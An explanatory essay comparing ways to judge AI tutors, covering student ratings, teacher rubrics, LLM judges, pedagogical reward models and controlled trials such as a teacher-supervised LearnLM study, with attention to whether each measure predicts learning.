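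StudentBench could not measure this advantage of a well-liked tutor, because its students were paid to stay for the full hour. The researchers also excluded AI sessions in which students participated too little, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Of the sessions that met the other criteria, this rule removed 3.3% of those with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15.0% of those with Opus 5. Restoring these sessions barely changed the average gain across all AI tutors. But students at home, with no payment and no fixed hour, could give up much more easily.

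*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* describes a semester-long cybersecurity course in which 309 students worked through nine modules of practical challenges with an AI tutor based on GPT-4o. About 90% consulted the tutor in the second module, but 59% did in the last. Students valued its constant availability but reported that it became less useful as the material grew harder. The drop fits the idea that students leave a tutor when they stop finding it helpful, although some may simply have attempted fewer of the later challenges.

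The researchers also sorted conversations of at least four student messages into two styles. Students tended to start "Proactive" conversations with specific questions about a step or an idea. They tended to start "Reactive" ones confused, then repeatedly paste in code and error messages. Students completed more challenges after Proactive conversations, and the gap grew from under 1% on introductory material to 14.3% on the most advanced.

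Students chose their own style, so it may not have caused the gap. The researchers also warn that completing a challenge may not show learning, since the tutor was available throughout. Still, an average rating for this tutor would combine students who used it in very different ways, and a new student's own style might predict their results better than that average would.

High ratings don't guarantee that students will use a chatbot tutor enough to benefit. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students training to become tutors through short lessons on skills such as giving praise and responding to a pupil's mistakes. In each lesson, the researchers randomly decided whether to offer the student optional feedback from GPT-3.5 on one written answer. All students also received feedback on whether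 their answers were correct, and each lesson ended with a test without feedback.

Students who received the AI feedback could rate it as "helpful", "not helpful" or "incorrect". Of the 332 ratings, 312 (94%) were "helpful". Students chose whether to request the feedback and whether to rate it, so the ratings were probably more favorable than the average student's would have been. Because nearly all the ratings were the same, they were also of little use for comparing lessons. After adjusting for which students tended to request feedback, Thomas and colleagues found significant benefits in only two of the seven lessons (0.33 and 0.28 standard deviations).

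Across all the lessons, students who received the AI feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who didn't (plausible range 0.01 to 0.19). Some of that difference may be because students who ask for feedback differ from those who don't. Comparing students by whether they were randomly offered the feedback is fairer, because the group offered it includes students who ignored it. That group scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than students who weren't offered the feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Offering the feedback therefore had no detectable benefit overall, although nearly everyone who rated it called it helpful.

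Getting students to use a tutor more may not be enough either. NSSA reports that having a person supervise and encourage students made them engage more with AI tutoring but did not raise their achievement, because they still used it too little. A rating that predicts whether students return is useful only if they return often enough and learn from the tutor when they do.

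## Are ratings by teachers a better guide than ratings by students?

Teachers can spot faults in a tutor's reply that students miss, such as a wrong diagnosis of a mistake. Their ratings are therefore a better guide to whether a reply is accurate and follows good teaching practice. There is much less evidence that these ratings predict how much students learn. StudentBench's experts, for example, saw clear differences between AI tutors' lesson plans, but the study detected no differences in how much students learned from the tutors.

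### Eight questions in place of one

A developer can't learn what to fix from a helpfulness rating of 3 out of 5. A pedagogical rubric replaces the single question with narrower ones about what the reply does. In 2025, Kaushal Maurya and colleagues published one such rubric, with eight criteria for judging replies to a student who has made a mistake. For most criteria, the rater chooses "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Niousha and colleagues adapted the rubric for their Berkeley study.

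Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6 and the tutor replies, "Good try, but that's not quite right. The pieces have to be the same size before you can add them. Can you try again?" A rater might score the reply as follows.

| Criterion | Best score | This reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a mistake | Yes | Yes | It tells the student that the sum is wrong |
| Locates the mistake | Yes | To some extent | It mentions unequal pieces, but not that the student added the bottom numbers |
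| Reveals the answer | No | No | It doesn't give 3/4 |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | Yes | Yes | The rule is true and applies here |
| Makes the next step clear | Yes | To some extent | It doesn't suggest turning the half into quarters |
| Fits what the student has said | Yes | Yes | It responds to the student's own sum |
| Tone | Encouraging or neutral | Encouraging | It praises the attempt |
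| Sounds natural | Yes | Yes | A teacher might say it |

The reply gets the best score on six of the eight criteria, and the developer can see from the other two what to improve. A student who wanted to finish the exercise might prefer a reply that simply gave 3/4, but that reply would fail the third criterion.

Teachers can still disagree when the questions are narrower. Another teacher might think that mentioning the size of the pieces locates the mistake well enough. The two experts in Shin and colleagues' study were almost equally strict, yet they often approved different replies.

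A rubric also depends on a theory of good teaching. In this one, revealing the answer is always a fault, although a full solution sometimes teaches a student more than a hint. Researchers who add the eight scores together give every criterion equal weight, so a reply that gives away the answer in a natural voice could score the same as a good hint that sounds robotic.

### Who writes the criteria, and who applies them?

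Researchers can also write separate criteria for each conversation. Scale AI's *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses such criteria for 1,490 conversations in six subjects, including calculus, biology and computer science, at American high-school level. The experts who wrote the criteria had at least a bachelor's degree and had tutored or worked in the subject. For each conversation they wrote an ideal reply and then 3 to 39 pass-or-fail criteria, for a total of 15,220. The students were invented, and language models helped to draft their follow-up messages, which experts then edited.

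A reply earns five points for meeting a critical criterion and one for meeting an ordinary one. It loses five points for some serious faults. The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn. Suppose a reply can earn five points for identifying a misconception and one for each of three ordinary criteria, and loses five for revealing the answer. A reply that misses only one ordinary criterion scores 7 out of 8, or 88%. If it also reveals the answer, it scores 2 out of 8, or 25%.

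An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. To test it, the researchers had three experts judge each of 2,475 criteria from 250 conversations. Average agreement was 0.75 between one expert and the others, and 0.78 between the LLM judge and the experts. The judge can therefore stand in for one of these experts reasonably well, at least when the criteria are this specific. This is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that students learn more from replies with higher scores.

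One result suggests that TutorBench scores can penalise good teaching. GPT-5 scored 55.3%, while ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to encourage deeper learning, scored 46.9%. Study mode's replies often contained part of an explanation followed by a question for the student. A human tutor might do the same, but TutorBench scores a single reply, so it gives no credit for anything the tutor would have said next. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because study mode also met fewer criteria when its replies were complete. In one published example, a reply to a student described a faulty solution as sound.

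*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) trained a small reward model specifically to judge teaching. It used four principles: a tutor should be correct, give hints instead of answers, let students fix their own mistakes, and not overload them. The model was trained on pairs of replies in which one followed these principles better than the other. Many of the pairs came from replies that people had already scored with Maurya's rubric.

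The researchers tested several judges on 482 pairs, each containing a novice teacher's reply and an expert teacher's improved version. Their reward model chose the expert's version 84% of the time. General language models chose it less than 70% of the time, even when their instructions included detailed teaching guidelines. Reward models trained on general chat preferences did only slightly better than chance, although they had scored well on RewardBench, the test that Wang and colleagues also used. Those models had learned which answers people tend to prefer, so their poor results suggest that what people prefer in an answer often differs from what makes it good teaching.

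The 84% figure has a weakness because the experts who improved the replies and the researchers who chose the training pairs both favored questions and hints over answers. The figure therefore measures how well the reward model detects this style of teaching, not whether the style works for every student. A company that trained a chatbot on the model's scores might get one that asks questions endlessly. Macina and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation, and they don't intend their benchmark to replace studies of learning.

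They also found that knowing the subject wasn't enough to score well. Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for mathematical reasoning, solved 88% of the problems, but the reward model scored its replies higher than those of human teachers only 6% of the time.

### A blind comparison of human and AI tutors

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared human tutors with an AI tutor built on GPT-4, with added rules to keep it from giving wrong feedback. The researchers collected 210 pairs of conversations about maths word problems, with a human tutor in one conversation of each pair and the AI tutor in the other. An older language model played the student in every conversation. The researchers hired 35 online workers who said they had taught to rate the tutors, and didn't tell them that any of the tutors or students were AIs.

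For each pair of conversations, five raters chose the better one on each of four qualities or called the two equal. A vote for the AI counted as +1 and a vote for the human as −1, so a pair's score on each quality could run from −5 to +5.

| Quality | Average score | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Scaffolding (helping without giving the answer) | 0.55 | 0.17 |
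| Conciseness | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The AI led on all four, although its lead on engagement could easily be due to chance. The leads were small. Without ties, a score of 0.65 would mean about 2.8 votes for the AI and 2.2 for the human. The low kappas also show that the raters often disagreed about which tutor was better.

The results for conciseness suggest that raters asked about one quality don't always judge that quality alone. The AI's full conversation had more messages than the human's in 135 pairs and fewer in 68. Raters had a 74% chance of choosing the AI as more concise when its conversation was shorter, but only a 40% chance of choosing the human when the human's was shorter. Raters saw only the first five turns, and the human tutors may have started slowly and sped up later. But raters may also have judged every quality by one general impression, since one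 rater's votes on different qualities matched each other more closely than different raters' votes on the same quality.

The raters also couldn't see the student's original solution, which affected their votes. When the AI continued from the student's correct steps, raters favored it on engagement (average score 1.42). When none of the student's work was usable and the AI restarted the problem, they favored the human tutor (average −0.84). Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the raters saw no reason to restart and took it as a failure to engage with the student.

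The study is weak evidence that AI tutors teach better than people. Nobody verified the raters' teaching experience. The human tutors were also online workers, and they were typing to a simulated student that couldn't become discouraged. Their spelling mistakes may have counted against them. The results do show that people who say they have taught can prefer an AI's text when they don't know its source.

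Three language models made the same comparisons. They favored the AI much more strongly than the human raters did, and their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' scores. TutorBench's LLM judge probably matched experts better because it checked specific points, such as whether a reply named the student's error, rather than a broad quality such as empathy.

### Correct answers marked unhelpful

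A correct answer can still be unsuitable for a particular course. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, studied conversations between an AI assistant and 248 students on a beginners' Python course in Japan. Some correct answers counted as unhelpful because they used methods the course hadn't covered or needed details the student hadn't given. All the answers to conceptual questions were correct, but only 89.7% were helpful. The published percentages fit a sample of 29 such answers, so the gap may represent only three answers.

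Two researchers, rather than students or a panel of teachers, gave these ratings. They read a sample of the conversations and applied a codebook, which they had refined after discussions with the course's instructors. The codebook classed any solution beyond the scope of the course as unhelpful, even if it worked. In a reliability check, they agreed on helpfulness 100% of the time, which is much easier with a rule like this. The rule makes sense for a beginners' course, but the researchers couldn't tell whether an advanced solution had confused a particular student or taught them something.

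In a survey after the course, 95% of respondents agreed that AI was helpful for learning programming. This doesn't contradict the researchers' ratings, because the survey was about the tool as a whole, not individual answers. Some students also noticed one of the problems the researchers had found. They complained that the assistant didn't know what they were learning in class and might use material they hadn't covered.

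### What students did with the feedback

The Berkeley study adds evidence of what students did next, which neither a rubric nor a rating provides. Niousha and colleagues examined 10,235 code submissions for ten programming problems, along with the AI tutor's comments on them. In autumn 2024, 681 students made 3,188 of these submissions and received comments from a basic tutor. In autumn 2025, 958 students made the other 7,047 and received comments from a newer version. Both tutors used GPT-4, but the newer one first picked likely misconceptions from a list that instructors had written, then addressed them in its comment.

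GPT-4.1 judged every comment on the eight criteria. It also compared each submission with the student's next one to check whether the student had used each sentence of the comment and applied it correctly. For example, a student who acts on three of a comment's four sentences and gets two right has used 75% of the comment and correctly applied 67% of what they used.

To check GPT-4.1's judgements, two people judged only 20 of the exchanges themselves. On the rubric, their kappa with each other was 0.76, while GPT-4.1's kappas with them were 0.65 and 0.44. Agreement was higher on whether students had used the comments and applied them correctly.

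The table gives five of the rubric criteria. Both tutors scored above 95% on the other three. The last two rows show the range of averages across five assignments.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a mistake | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Locates the mistake | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| Gives correct, relevant guidance | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Makes the next step clear | 89.2% | 88.0% |
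| Share of the comment that students used | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Share of used advice applied correctly | 26–60% | 52–56% |

The newer tutor scored higher on six of the eight rubric criteria, each by less than 6 points. The two tutors tied on tone, and the newer one scored slightly lower on making the next step clear. The difference in use was larger, ranging from 9 to 21 points across assignments. Students also applied the newer tutor's advice correctly much more often in the first two assignments. There was no clear difference in the third and fifth, and the older tutor did slightly better in the fourth.

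The rubric scores couldn't differ much because both tutors were already close to 100%. A measure of use can still separate two tutors at that level, which is a good reason to collect it. But the students also changed between the semesters, and those in 2025 may have had more practice at working with AI. GPT-4.1 also had to infer use from changes in the code, and a student might have made the same change after reading the failed test. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to assign tutors at random within one semester.

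Students' use of advice can also be a misleading measure. When the older tutor's comments revealed the answer, students correctly applied 67.8% of the advice they used, compared with 50.9% when the comments didn't. For the newer tutor, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, although it revealed the answer in only about 25 comments. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying. A university that chose tutors only by how well students applied their advice would therefore favor those that give answers away. Using the rubric avoids this problem, because a revealed answer counts as a fault even when the student's code then works.

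### Does use predict ratings better than teaching quality does?

Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' ratings are more strongly associated with how students used the comments than with the comments' teaching quality. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "helpful" and used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a helpful rating vary with each measure. They fitted one model with the rubric criteria, another with use and correct application, and a third with all of these.

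The models' pseudo-R² values are too low to support a strong version of this conclusion. Pseudo-R² measures how much a model improves on one with no predictors, and 0 means no improvement. It was 0.0048 for the rubric, 0.0047 for use and application, and 0.0064 for everything together. Every model also included which tutor the student had, so some of this improvement comes from the difference between the semesters. Knowing a comment's rubric scores and what the student did with it barely helps to predict the rating.

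There is a better argument for a weaker version of the claim. The two measures of use and application predicted ratings as well as the seven rubric criteria did (the researchers left out tone because every comment passed). Both measures had clear positive associations with ratings, while only two of the rubric criteria had a detectable association in the combined model. In that model, the odds of a helpful rating were 54% higher when a student used the whole comment than when they used none of it, and a similar 42% higher when the comment gave correct, relevant guidance. Comments that recognised a mistake got lower ratings, other things being equal, perhaps because students don't find it helpful to hear only that they are wrong.

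The rating question should also have favored correct application as a predictor, because its top option was for comments that led to working code. It is surprising that correct application didn't predict these ratings better.

Students rated about 30% of the comments in 2024 and 41% in 2025, so missing ratings may have affected the results too. The study also didn't test students unaided, so it can't show whether the rubric, the use of comments or the ratings came closest to measuring learning.

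### Teachers who could change the reply

In a British trial, teachers judged an AI's messages before students saw them. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform, studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google tuned for teaching. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the question again.

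The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to short, prewritten hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each message, and had to be willing to send it as their own.

They approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, often an emoji. A later review of their edits found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was to adjust the pace of the conversation so that the student didn't become exasperated. Another 19.5% changed the tone.

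| | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring learning, because students answered that question before receiving any help with it. Students did 5.5 points better after supervised LearnLM sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM's sessions were better at 93.6%.

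The table also shows how much immediate success can exaggerate a benefit. Human tutors beat written hints by about 26 points on the second try, but by only 4.5 points on the next unit. Even the next unit is a limited test, because it came soon afterwards and students could guess from four options.

The approval rate shows that teachers found most of the messages good enough to send. It doesn't show that students learned more from the messages teachers liked best, because the researchers didn't compare sessions with many edits to sessions with few. The results also don't apply to LearnLM working alone, since a teacher checked every message. A supervisor looking after several students at once may also approve a message that is merely acceptable.

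Students' ratings, like their results, were higher with tutoring than with written hints. The average helpfulness rating was 3.9 out of 5 for tutoring and 3.6 for hints, but only 27 students answered, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The ratings also combined both kinds of tutoring, so we can't tell from them whether students preferred the kind from which they may have learned more.

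### What teachers notice and what they miss

Teachers' judgements add most when spotting a fault requires knowing the subject. When students in Ma and colleagues' study asked the assistant to correct their code, only 80% of its answers were right, and its attempted improvements sometimes broke working code. A beginner may accept such a change because they can't tell which version is better. A missed misconception is even harder to notice. If a tutor explains the right method clearly but never finds out why the student chose the wrong one, the student can't know that anything is missing. Students can easily see when a tutor gives away the answer, but they may not mind.

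Teachers can judge more when they see more of the student. The British supervisors followed each conversation as it happened, and all five whom the researchers interviewed said LearnLM's questions could go on too long. One described students who had the answer and wanted to leave, but were asked to explain their reasoning again. A rater who scored each of those questions separately might have approved them all. Some supervisors had also helped the same student before, and LearnLM had no record of that help.

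Even these supervisors couldn't tell what a student would remember a month later, and a teacher who reads a transcript can't tell whether the student understood a hint or just guessed. Students know more than teachers about their own confusion, boredom and effort. To find out whose ratings better predict learning, researchers could have teachers and students rate the same conversations, then compare both sets of ratings with the students' scores on an unaided test. Neither the Berkeley study nor the British trial did this.
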